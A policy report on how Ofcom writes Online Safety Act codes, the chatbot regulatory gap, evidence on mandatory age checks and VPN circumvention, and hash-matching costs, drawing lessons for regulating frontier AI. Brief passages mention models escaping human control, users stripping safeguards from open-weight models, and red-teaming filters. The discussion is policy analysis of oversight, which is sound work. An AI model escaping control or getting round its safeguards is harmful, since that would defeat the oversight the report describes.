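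Reading developers' risk assessments would achieve little unless the regulator could also run or commission its own tests. Even then, it would have weak grounds for overruling a low rating where no accepted test exists, as may be the case for the risk of a model escaping human control. The law would have to say whether an uncertain risk counts as low until the regulator shows it is high, or as high until the developer shows it is low. Ofcom's advice to be cautious points to counting it as high, which would be safer but could hold back models that turn out to be harmless.

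## How long does it take a regulator to write and change its measures?

Each time Ofcom has written measures under the Online Safety Act, it has taken about 15 to 19 months from the start of consultation to the date the measures take effect.

Ofcom began consulting on its first illegal content codes in November 2023, within weeks of the Act becoming law. It published the codes in December 2024 and they took effect in March 2025. It then consulted on a package called Additional Safety Measures from 30 June to 20 October 2025. Ofcom fast-tracked two of those measures in 2026, before publishing its main decisions on 16 November.

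| Measures | Consultation opened | Ofcom's decision | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First illegal content codes | November 2023 | December 2024 | March 2025 | 16 months |
| Hash-matching for intimate images | 30 June 2025 | 18 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 15 months |
| Crisis protocol | 30 June 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 16 months |
| Rest of the second package | 30 June 2025 | 16 November 2026 | Expected early 2027 | About 19 months |

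### Where the months go

The *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, from the government's technology department (DSIT), describes the last part of the process, which the Act fixes. Ofcom sends its draft code to the Secretary of State, who can order changes only for certain public-policy reasons and then lays the draft before Parliament. Either House can reject it within 40 days. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code, which takes effect 21 days later.

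These waiting periods add up to 61 days, but they take longer in calendar time. The law firm Reed Smith's running timeline, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, shows that the crisis measures reached Parliament on 18 June 2026 and Ofcom issued them 116 days later, on 12 October. Parliament's summer break probably explains much of the difference, because counts of this kind normally leave out long recesses.

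Ofcom's own work takes up most of the time. After the second consultation closed, Ofcom took almost 13 months to decide on the main package and seven to eight months for each of the fast-tracked measures. The Act does not set the length of this stage, but legal duties create much of the work. Ofcom has to show that each measure is clear and proportionate, and a separate statute requires it to assess the effect on businesses, including very small ones. Since April 2026 it has also had to consider economic growth. DSIT concedes that robust figures were scarce for the intimate-image measure.

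A proposal may change very little before the regulator confirms it. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that certain services should prepare for emergencies. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety in the UK, where a surge in illegal or harmful content is very likely to be a cause or a result. The provider should write an internal plan for recognising and responding to a crisis. After a crisis, it should review how well the plan worked and keep a record, which Ofcom can demand. Large services at medium or high risk of the relevant harms should also give the police a direct line. Eleven months after the proposal, Ofcom broadly confirmed it. Most of the changes were clarifications, such as telling providers to put their plans into action as soon as reasonably practicable.

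The day after it announced this decision, Ofcom wrote to online services about unrest in Belfast and warned that people might use their platforms to provoke violence. It could remind them of their existing duties, but the crisis measures did not take effect for almost five months.

The package that Murray put to Parliament in November 2026 amends four codes and adds one on proactive technology, meaning software that looks for illegal content before any user reports it. The new code contains the recommendation on previously unidentified child abuse images. Unlike hash-matching, the tools for finding these images have to classify unfamiliar pictures, usually with a machine-learning model trained on examples, so they will make more classification errors.

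The changes to the existing codes recommend hash-matching for terrorist material and bans for users who share child abuse content. They also tighten the measures against grooming. They recommend that a provider that does not protect every account from contact by strangers use highly effective age assurance to find the accounts that need protection. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against more harms. If that round takes as long as the last one, its measures will take effect in the second half of 2028.

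### The chatbot gap

The codes can only cover services that the Act covers, and Parliament passed it when AI chatbots were new. The Act regulates services where people see each other's posts, search services and services that publish pornography. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), a legal commentary article, a chatbot is covered if it, or a service it is part of, meets one of these definitions. A chatbot is not covered if its users interact only with it, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. AI-generated images that people post on a social network are covered in the same way as their own photographs.

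For weeks around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, partly to determine whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content before it introduced or changed Grok. X then stopped Grok from making intimate images of people, and Ofcom said it would continue investigating. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that Ofcom could act because Grok was part of X, and that a chatbot operating separately from any regulated service might have been beyond its powers.

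On 16 February the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, promised to close the gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. He said that "the legislation struggles to keep up" with the technology (Ziady, 2026, *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*). The government also wanted powers to update online safety rules within months, according to Help Net Security's *UK sets course for stricter AI chatbot regulation* (2026).

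On 18 March the House of Lords voted to go further by making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) predicted that the government would oppose this because it preferred regulation. Law firms' summaries of the final Act differ on whether the offence survived. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) includes it, but the longer list of offences in Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) does not.

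The government's own amendment became section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The section lets the Secretary of State amend any part of the Online Safety Act, apart from its definition of harm, to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI services to commit priority offences. An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small share of its content. Ministers could require these services to assess and reduce risks. They could also extend Ofcom's duty to keep a Register of Risks and let Ofcom write a code for the services.

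That power has been in force since April, but it does not itself impose any duty on chatbot providers. Ministers first have to write regulations and get both Houses to approve them. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, they must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations by then. They do not appear to have laid any by late November, and Winston Taylor does not expect the new duties before 2027.

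Therefore, more than ten months after the Grok investigation began, a standalone chatbot outside the original definitions still had no duties under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that two thirds of adults used AI chatbots. In October, Ofcom had decided not to recommend adding chatbot content to the Act's list of material harmful to children, because new legislation might deal with it. Once the regulations exist, Ofcom will have to write measures to go with them, which at its usual pace would take until well into 2028.

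The change will also leave some problems out. Lorna Woods called it "a partial solution" and told Yan that a rule about chatbots had to concern illegal activity to fit into a bill on crime, although chatbots also raise concerns about mental health and addiction.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure of their progress called the time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people doing. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, although it may finish them much faster.

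METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by the AI forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), gave 4 to 4.5 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months. All three use the same kind of measurement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between different kinds would be. Anthropic also has a commercial interest because it sells AI models.

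Ofcom laid its main package before Parliament 16 and a half months after opening its second consultation. If the length of the tasks that the best model can do doubles every four months, it would grow about 17-fold in that time, for example from one hour to 17 hours. The increase would be about sixfold with METR's doubling time of 196 days, and about fiftyfold with a doubling time of 89 days.

METR has warned against relying too much on its recent figures. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and one of the newest models had already reached at least that level. It also said that the figures it published in June were not robust. The seventeenfold rise is therefore an extrapolation. The rise is in models' ability to complete long tasks, so it does not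 mean that models became seventeen times as dangerous.

METR issued an updated set of tests in January, and by May, a little over three months later, they could no longer reliably measure the strongest model. Ofcom's crisis measures took longer than that to go from decision to taking effect. A code for frontier AI that named those tests and made the safe harbour depend on a score could have been out of date before it was in force.

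### In defence of a slower process

Ofcom put a limited set of measures into force in its first codes rather than wait until it had one for every risk, and it began consulting on additions three months later. It publishes the responses it receives and its reasons for each decision, so companies and charities can see what is likely to come next and argue about it.

Providers also have to meet the Act's general duties while Ofcom is still writing the measures, and Ofcom can press them to do so. In May 2026, six months before the tighter grooming measures reached Parliament, some of the largest services used by children promised stronger protections against grooming after Ofcom demanded them. Such promises are easier to withdraw than a duty, but they show that a regulator can sometimes get providers to act before it finishes a code.

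How quickly a measure goes out of date depends partly on how detailed it is. The crisis protocol does not describe any particular crisis, so a provider can use the same plan for a riot, a terrorist attack or an event nobody anticipated. A frontier AI code could require a developer to have a tested plan for withdrawing a model, whatever the model turns out to do. As with any broad measure, it may be hard to tell a poor plan from a good one until the developer needs it.

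Consultation also improves measures. About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the intimate-image proposal, and some warned that databases containing unchecked images could cause services to flag lawful images. A frontier AI regulator would need such criticism even more, because it would know less about the technology than the companies do. With only a few developers to consult, it could probably work faster than Ofcom, but those companies could slow it down by disputing every draft.

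### Changing measures faster

A regulator can shorten the process by keeping the stable part of a requirement in the code and putting the part that dates quickly in guidance, which it can change without going back to Parliament. Ofcom already does some of this. Under its intimate-image measure, providers should have people check an appropriate proportion of matches, and Ofcom chose to write separate guidance on what that proportion might be. A code for frontier AI could require tests for dangerous capabilities, and guidance could list the current tests.

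A safe harbour covers measures in the code, so if the tests that matter are in guidance, a developer cannot be sure that passing them is enough. A rule could solve this by referring to an outside document "as amended from time to time", so that the rule changes whenever the document does. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows this for certain regulations about keeping online data after a child dies. If a rule on AI tests did the same, whoever maintained the list of tests would need to be independent of developers, because they would have real power over them with little scrutiny from Parliament.

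Expiry dates would address the opposite problem, measures that stay in force after they stop working. The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to keep its codes under review, but DSIT notes that the intimate-image amendments have no review clause of their own. The EU Code of Practice has a review cycle. A stricter version for frontier AI would end a measure's safe harbour after, say, a year unless the regulator renewed it. The developer's general duty would still apply, but following the expired measure would no longer guarantee compliance. Renewals would take staff time, and an understaffed regulator might approve them without much thought.

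Parliament can also set deadlines for ministers. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, another 2026 law, gave them three months to report on their plans for restricting children's access to online services, and then normally a year to lay the first regulations. The government announced a social media ban for under-16s in June 2026 and said the first rules could be in effect by spring 2027. That would be faster than any of Ofcom's codes so far, but deciding whom to keep off a service is simpler than specifying how to make it safe.

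Emergency powers are the fastest option. If there is a threat to public health, public safety or national security, the Secretary of State can direct Ofcom to make providers publish a statement of what they are doing about it. The *Online Safety Act 2023* also lets ministers make one group of regulations without Parliament's prior approval in urgent cases, but this exception does not cover the new power over AI services.

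Even that power worried several people Yan interviewed, because both Houses must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK warned that shortcuts leave gaps for companies to exploit. Owen Bennett, who used to work on online safety at Ofcom, feared the regime would lose public trust if the minister of the day could rewrite it. Elena Martellozzo, who researches online sexual abuse, was less worried because the powers apply only to specific harms.

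An emergency power over frontier AI could be limited in the same way. If the regulator had evidence of a serious danger, it could delay a model's release or restrict access to it for 60 days, after which the order would lapse unless Parliament had approved a longer one. The regulator would have to publish its reasons. Sixty days would often be too short to write a good measure, but it would give the regulator time to run its own tests before millions of people were using the model.

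## What happened when age checks became mandatory?

Age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, is the clearest test so far of a legally compulsory safety measure. Providers can replace most measures in Ofcom's codes with alternatives, but the Online Safety Act itself requires age checks for pornography. Ofcom has published a good deal of data on how companies, adults and children responded.

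### What the law requires

Companies that publish their own pornography have had to check ages since January 2025. These companies include the operators of certain generative AI tools, according to Ofcom's *Age checks to protect children online*. Services where users upload pornography had until 25 July 2025, when the Act's wider duties to protect children took effect. Those duties also cover content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A social network that allows any of this material must use age checks to keep children away from it, but a network that bans it does not have to check ages.

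Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* describes the main duty on pornography publishers as an outcome, which is that children should not normally be able to encounter the material. The Act also requires publishers to achieve this through age verification or estimation that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child.

*The Safety Net Pornography providers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bristows, explains Ofcom's four criteria for "highly effective" age checks. A check must be technically accurate (it gets ages right in laboratory tests), robust (it still does so in real conditions), reliable (it gives similar results from similar inputs) and fair (it avoids bias). Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, repeated these criteria in a joint statement in 2026 but did not say exactly how to assess them,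 as PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance for the Online Safety Act actually means* pointed out.

Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists seven methods that can be highly effective:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates the user's age from a photo or video of their face |
| Photo-ID matching | Software compares a new photo of the user with the one on a passport or similar document |
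| Credit card check | The card issuer confirms that the card is valid, and UK issuers give credit cards only to adults |
| Open banking | The user allows their bank to confirm that they are over 18 |
| Mobile operator check | The operator confirms that the phone has no child filter, which it removes only for customers who prove they are adults |
| Email-based age estimation | Software looks for other places where the user has given the address, such as a mortgage lender |
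| Digital identity service | The user proves their age once to a company, which then confirms it to other sites |

Ofcom rejects three common methods: asking users to state their age, taking a debit card payment (children can have debit cards) and banning under-18s in the terms of service. A provider can use a method that isn't on Ofcom's list of accepted methods if it meets the criteria. Wiggin's *Age assurance Ofcom publishes guidance* adds that a provider using a listed method must still make sure it works in practice.

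Facial age estimation is often wrong by a year or more, so with a cut-off of 18 it will let in a 17-year-old it estimates to be 19. Ofcom therefore recommends a "challenge age", like the one shops use when they sell alcohol. If the challenge age is 25, anyone estimated to be younger has to use a second method, such as photo ID. This catches more 17-year-olds but also makes many 22-year-olds do a second check. Ofcom also recommends liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera.

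### How many sites adopted checks

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) is based on information the regulator demanded from 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. Together they completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. All 32 offered at least one of the listed methods. On the pornography services, facial age estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks up to November. Ofcom chose the services and warns that they do not represent the industry.

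It also looked at the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK. By June 2026, 64 of them had age checks, up from 41 in August 2025, and these included all of the top ten. Another ten blocked visitors from the UK, and the remaining 26 showed pornography to anyone. When Ofcom grouped about 200 sites by traffic, around 90% of the busier ones had checks, but no more than 25% of the quieter ones did.

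The top 100 adult sites attract only a little over 20% of UK visitors to adult sites, so their adoption rate covers a minority of the market. The number of top 100 sites with age checks has also fallen since January 2026, because sites without checks have become more popular and entered the top 100.

Age checks cost a median of about 6p each, near the bottom of the 5p to 30p range that Ofcom had predicted. Losing visitors cost pornography sites more than the checks did, especially sites that depend on advertising. Some small services told Ofcom that costs had led sites to close or block UK users.

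### Where the visitors went

Ofcom used Similarweb's web traffic estimates to follow about 21,000 adult services and found that daily visitors fell by roughly a third after the checks began. Among 58 pornography services, traffic fell sharply at those that introduced checks in July 2025 and stayed broadly stable at those that never did. Ten of the 17 services without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

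Some of the apparent fall may be due to people whom Similarweb could no longer identify as being in the UK. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so a site may treat someone in Leeds as a visitor from the Netherlands. Similarweb's figures include people who turn on a VPN at the start of a session but not those who already had one running. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025 to 2.2 million, and were still at about that level in Ofcom's latest analysis. Ofcom had earlier reported that use dropped back after an initial spike, but revised this when it changed data supplier. The figures do not include users' ages or their reasons for using a VPN.

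Estimates for a single site also vary widely. The Independent (2025) reported Ofcom figures showing that Pornhub's UK visitors fell by 13%, from 11.3 million in August 2024 to 9.8 million in August 2025. Pornhub told the BBC that its UK visits had fallen by 77%, according to TechRadar's *The age verification effect*. Both figures could be right, since someone who used to visit every day and now visits once a month still counts as one visitor. The company also has an interest in showing that the law sends people to its less scrupulous competitors.

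The best evidence on how adults respond comes from the United States, where 25 states have passed age verification laws since 2023. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 internet users. They compared people in states where Pornhub had blocked access with people in states where it had not. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions:

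- about 50 hours had been on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there
- 30 hours continued on restricted sites through VPNs
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws
- 10 hours stopped.

So people found a way to continue 40 of the 50 hours of viewing that the restrictions affected. The study covers only adults and leaves out private browsing, which many people use for pornography. British results are probably somewhat better, because Pornhub blocked everyone in most of the American states, including adults who would have proved their age, and its two largest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, largely ignored the laws. Both competitors now have checks in the UK.

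British adults report similar behaviour. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, polled more than 3,700 people for *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026). It found that 45% of pornography users had visited sites that did not comply with the rules. Ofcom cites the same research's finding that 47% of the adults surveyed had cut down on pornography since the checks began.

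### What children saw

The evidence is weakest on whether the law achieves its purpose of protecting children. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used software to track devices used by 701 children aged 8 to 14, for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these children, 8% visited a pornography service. Half of the 8% visited only services with age checks, while the other half visited at least one service without checks and so most likely saw pornography.

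Of the visits that lasted at least one second, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met an age check and left. Where a site placed its check also seemed to matter. Ofcom's code recommends showing nothing until the user has passed, but some sites display pictures of clothed people first. Children spent nearly 12 hours in total on these sites, about twice as long as on sites that opened with a blank page. XVideos, a very popular site, accounted for more than half of those 12 hours, so the difference may partly reflect which sites children already knew.

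Ofcom ran an earlier round of this study before the duties took effect in July 2025. It then changed how it recruited children and checked the data, and it says the two rounds are not comparable, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 8%. Only five children visited pornography services in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more services than before. In the first round, one 14-year-old boy used only Pornhub, for 26 minutes. In the second, he tried 25 services over about an hour and spent 25 minutes on one that had no age checks.

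Five children are too few to support a national estimate. The study missed some of the activity it was meant to detect, because turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switched off the tracker. It did not include 15- to 17-year-olds, who may be more determined to get past the checks. Ofcom left one child out of most of the averages because that child had spent more time on pornography sites than all the others combined. None of the sites that child used had age checks.

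Search engines helped children find unprotected sites. Of the children who visited pornography services, 62% came straight from a search engine at least once. In May 2026 Ofcom searched Google for general pornography terms and found that a third of first-page results led to sites without protection. Search companies do not have the same duty to check ages, but they must minimise children's exposure to this content. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

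In spring 2025, before age checks became mandatory, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds surveyed remembered seeing at least one kind of harmful content online in the previous four weeks. At the end of the year, after the checks had become mandatory, 73% did, which Ofcom treats as little change. These figures are a poor test of the checks alone, because the list included bullying and hateful content, which age checks often do not affect. The proportion who had seen something that upset them fell from 29% to 24%. The share of 15- to 17-year-olds using at least one of the three most popular dating apps was 12% in both May and December 2025, but the December figure comes from only 118 teenagers. The dating services that Ofcom examined have since begun to tighten their checks.

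### Circumvention, privacy and enforcement

Children can defeat a check as well as avoid it. Ofcom heard of users presenting fake documents or images of someone else's face, and of parents or older siblings completing the check for a child. The trade association for age verification companies says such tricks normally succeed only where a service has weakened its safeguards, but the association's members sell those safeguards.

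In Ofcom's surveys, 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got round a strict age check in the past year, and 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN to reach age-restricted content or features. Ofcom concludes that circumvention "appears low", but notes that children may not admit to it. Both percentages are of all children surveyed, most of whom may never have tried to get past a check. In a separate survey of people who had used online pornography, 87% of the 16- and 17-year-olds who still used it had used a VPN at some point, for any reason.

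The privacy harms have fallen mainly on people who complied. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed a security breach involving 5CA, an outside customer service company. The breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, which staff had used to review appeals about age. Ofcom encourages appeals because software sometimes mistakes adults for children. But an adult who appeals may have to send a document, so appeals make the system fairer but can also create a store of identity documents for hackers to steal. Many services now say they delete such data within days or never hold it, though Ofcom's report relies on the services' own accounts.

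Stopping people from using VPNs to avoid age checks would also reduce their privacy. Ofcom already tells pornography providers in its guidance not to encourage children to use VPNs, and lawmakers in some places are discussing VPN bans. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) argues that restricting VPNs or Tor, a network for browsing anonymously, would severely limit people's rights to information and anonymity. Many employees also need a VPN to connect to work.

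Ofcom has enforced the duty more actively than its American counterparts did at first. By July 2026 it had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had since introduced checks or blocked UK users. It had fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million, including £1 million for AVS Group and £1.35 million for 8579 LLC. It prioritises services that are gaining users because they have no checks. Enforcement seems to work where Ofcom acts, but Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services.

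When the government announced its social media ban for under-16s in June 2026, it asked Ofcom for a rapid study, due by the end of October, of how services could check that someone is over 16. This is harder than checking that someone is an adult, because several existing methods don't work for 16-year-olds. They don't have credit cards, and many won't have a passport or driving licence to hand.

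### A method, a standard or a result?

The age assurance rules combine a required result, a standard and a list of methods. The required result is that children should not normally encounter pornography on a service. The standard is that checks must be highly effective, as defined by the four criteria. The list gives providers seven methods to start with, but they may use others. Judging the first year by each of the three gives a different verdict.

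All 32 companies Ofcom questioned offered a method on the list, so the policy succeeded by that measure, but their record against the standard is mixed. Five of the social media services checked users only when they tried to open adult material, and four of those five used facial age estimation without a challenge age. Two of the four dating services had no liveness detection. Ofcom could find these faults because it asked how companies had set up their checks as well as which ones they had bought.

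Another four social media services relied first on age inference, in which software guesses a user's age from their activity. This method is not on Ofcom's list. Ofcom compared the number of users these companies treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used the services. In some cases the companies' numbers were consistently lower. Users who were not logged in could account for part of the gap. Still, the comparison let Ofcom test a company's claim against evidence the company had not supplied.

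Ofcom concludes that good age checks work on individual services but not yet across the sector. Both can be true because a child can try several sites. Suppose each site's check wrongly admits 5% of the children who attempt it. If the errors are independent, a child who tries five sites has a 23% chance of getting into at least one. The real figure could be lower, because when one program estimates a child's age correctly, the next often will too. But if one of the five sites has no check, the child is certain to get in.

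A regulator can't fairly penalise Pornhub when a boy it turned away finds another site. Providers' legal duties therefore have to cover only their own services, and the regulator has to measure the wider result itself and use it to decide what to do next. Ofcom's first-year data would have been much more useful if, before July 2025, Ofcom had chosen a way to measure children's exposure and then kept to it.

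### Would users avoid AI safeguards in the same way?

An AI regulator could require developers to install safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with making biological weapons. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, would be the equivalent of a pornography site without checks. A skilled user can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what that user does with the model or take it back.

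Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. If that gap stayed the same and a code on AI filters took 16 months to write and bring into force, as Ofcom's first codes did, open-weight models would match the closed models that prompted the code about a year before the filters became compulsory. Four months is an overall estimate, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

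The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect. A pornography site without checks offers much the same thing as one with them, whereas a model that is four months behind is less capable. Safeguards on the strongest models could therefore give people time to, for example, fix security holes in important software before criminals have equally good tools. A regulator would also have far fewer companies to supervise, because training a model near the frontier costs far more than setting up a pornography site. It could apply the same tests to open-weight developers before release, although it would struggle to enforce them against companies abroad.

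Some AI safeguards do not depend on users. If a developer has to protect its model from theft, or monitor it for attempts to escape human control, nobody can undo that work by switching to another product. People can use a VPN to avoid a check that a site applies only to British visitors, but not to avoid a model's training to refuse certain requests, because that training changes the model for everyone.

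In other ways the problem is worse for AI. Age checks can do a lot of good even if determined teenagers get past them, because they stop younger children from stumbling on pornography. Filters that block help with biological weapons are there to stop determined users, who are also the most likely to look for an unfiltered model, and one success could be a catastrophe. An AI regulator could not wait for national figures on harm, as Ofcom can. It would have to hire skilled people to try to get dangerous help from both the filtered models and the best open-weight models, to find out how much the filters were still preventing.

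## What happens when large platforms' practices become everyone's obligations?

Large platforms were already doing much of what Ofcom's first illegal content code describes, whereas age checks were new to many of the sites that had to introduce them. Ofcom says some of its measures push the whole industry to improve, while others codify what certain providers already do and push other high-risk services to do the same. Codifying existing practice makes a code easier to write and defend, but it can also burden small services with procedures designed for big companies, while the big companies have little to change.

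### Where the measures came from

Hash-matching for known child abuse images is the clearest example. Long before the code, Microsoft licensed the hash-matching tool PhotoDNA to other companies, and charities maintained the databases of hashes. *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), the statement Ofcom published with the final code, reports that Match Group, which runs dating apps, did not believe it had seen any false matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection told Ofcom that it had issued more than 39 million removal requests based on hash matches and that errors were rare. Microsoft said its staff review matches even when the hash comes from a trusted charity, a practice similar to the human checks in Ofcom's code.

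For content moderation, Ofcom copied large platforms' practices in less detail. It considered specifying how providers should organise moderation or what results they should achieve, but there was no agreement on the best approach and it feared disrupting the sector. Its measures require a moderation system and, for large and multi-risk services, written policies, performance targets, enough staff and training. Some respondents noted that this reflected industry practice. A smaller service with two medium risks therefore has to set up a modest version of a big platform's moderation department, although it can decide how that department works.

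Another measure applies only to platforms that already put a badge on the profiles of well-known people or paying users. A large service that does this and is at medium or high risk of fraud or foreign interference should apply clear internal policies to the scheme and explain to users what the badge means.

When some companies already use a measure, a regulator has evidence that it is feasible and some idea of its cost. The regulator can also concentrate on companies that have fallen behind. Ofcom expected its first codes to raise protection most for users of smaller, medium-sized and riskier services. It based its cost estimates on companies that did not already have a measure, because those that did would pay very little.

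### What hash-matching costs

In an annex to the same statement, Ofcom estimated the costs and benefits of hash-matching for three hypothetical services. The benefits include only the value of preventing sexual abuse in which an offender has contact with a child.

| Service | Cost to build | Annual running cost | Annual benefit | Benefit per £1 of cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-sharing, 70,000 monthly UK users, high risk | £17,000 to £339,000 | £8,000 to £91,000 | £72,000 | £0.50 to £7.20 |
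| Other service, 700,000 users, high risk | £17,000 to £339,000 | £33,000 to £150,000 | £314,000 | £2.00 to £10.80 |
| Other service, 7 million users, medium risk | £17,000 to £339,000 | £118,000 to £224,000 | £692,000 | £3.20 to £7.10 |

The lowest estimate of the build cost is based on about two months' work by a software engineer, and similar time from other staff, to connect the service to an outside company's system. The highest is based on 18 months at double the median wage.

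Ofcom based much of the rest of its estimate on companies that already scan. It expected the hypothetical middle service to make about 300 reports of child abuse images a year, based on the reporting rate of a similar high-risk service. Another company employed roughly one moderator for every 500 reports, so the service would need most of one person's time, at a cost of £18,000 to £55,000. Ofcom expected police to be able to act on 32 of the reports and to protect one child for every ten of those, or about three children a year. It then multiplied the number of children protected by a Home Office estimate of the cost of abuse, about £108,000 per victim.

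The estimate of children protected is the weakest part of Ofcom's analysis. Ofcom assumed that 40% of the children UK police protect from sexual abuse are protected because of reports from hash-matching of public content. It based this figure on one expert's range of 30% to 50%. But it put no monetary value on sparing victims the knowledge that their images are still circulating, so the total benefit is probably higher than it estimated. Google objected that such broad averages could not produce reliable cost estimates for individual companies.

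Ofcom originally proposed exempting file-sharing services with fewer than 70,000 monthly UK users. It dropped the threshold because some smaller services hosted far more of this material than the one it had modelled, and because offenders might move to services below the threshold. Open Rights Group (2025), a digital rights campaign group, records that Ofcom later proposed also covering any high-risk file-storage or file-sharing service, whatever its size, for terrorist material.

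This decision extended the measure to services smaller than any Ofcom had modelled. The benefit shrinks with the number of users, but the cost of building and maintaining a system does not. At Ofcom's lowest cost estimates, the measure would break even for a file-sharing service with an average amount of abuse material and about 7,000 users. For smaller services, the measure is worth its cost only if the service has an unusually large amount of such material or if there are enough benefits that Ofcom could not price. Both are plausible for a high-risk service. But the provider pays all of the cost while the benefit goes to children elsewhere, so a measure can be well worth the money for society as a whole and still bankrupt the provider.

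### Small services that closed

After the consultation, Ofcom applied fewer measures to small services posing little risk. Most of the remaining measures follow directly from the Act. Ofcom's main additions are that providers should name someone responsible for compliance and remove accounts run by banned terrorist organisations. It expects all its additions together to cost very little.

Some people who ran small forums still decided to close them. On the day Ofcom published the codes in December 2024, Dee Kitchen, who ran a London cycling forum, announced plans to close it in March 2025, along with around 300 other small forums on the same platform. Kitchen ran them without profit and feared personal liability and legal costs in the tens of thousands of pounds. The Hamster Forum closed that March. Its owner said it had always been safe but could not meet the compliance requirements. Nobody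 seems to have a reliable count of such closures. Volunteers who shut a forum don't have to tell anyone why, and some might have given up anyway.

These forums probably needed none of the expensive measures, but their owners had to work through daunting documents to find that out. Tim Bernard (2023), a technology policy analyst, noted in *The Online Safety Act: Royal Assent Was Only the Beginning* that the first consultation ran to 1,714 pages of substantive content by one expert's count. Its 390-page annex on recognising illegal content explained when a curved blade counts as an antique. Providers can avoid most judgements about legality by banning anything that might be illegal, but Bernard expected this to lead platforms to remove legal posts too. Ofcom's cost estimates for individual measures do not capture owners' worry about being responsible for complying with a law they do not fully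 understand.

One respondent told Ofcom it would be "very sad if the harmless parts" of the internet were destroyed by measures aimed at the harmful parts. Ofcom agreed that losing low-risk services would almost certainly be bad for users, but its *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act* responds that harm can exist on the smallest services as well as the largest. A provider with good reason to rate its risks as low needs only basic measures, such as removing illegal content it becomes aware of.

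### Small services that are dangerous

Ofcom is stricter with small services that pose serious risks. It accepts that its measures could force some of them to leave the UK, but says this would not make the measures disproportionate. If a service causes a lot of harm and its provider cannot afford to reduce the harm, users may be better off without the service.

Ofcom's early enforcement followed this approach. Its first investigation of an individual service under the Act, in April 2025, concerned a suicide forum. That June it began investigating several file-sharing services over child abuse images, and by October some had introduced hash-matching while others had blocked UK users. Ofcom also fined 4chan, a message board far smaller than the main social networks, £20,000 for not answering its requests for information.

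The code covers some of these services less well than the enforcement record suggests. Most of the general management and moderation measures apply to smaller services only if they are multi-risk. Charities pointed out that a suicide forum or a site for sharing stolen intimate images might be extremely dangerous in just one way. Ofcom kept the rule, but acknowledged that at least some of the measures might help on such services and promised to consult on extending them. Offenders can also move to small services with low risk ratings. Ofcom's answer is that those services will then have to raise their ratings, but they only have to review them once a year, so the change could take months.

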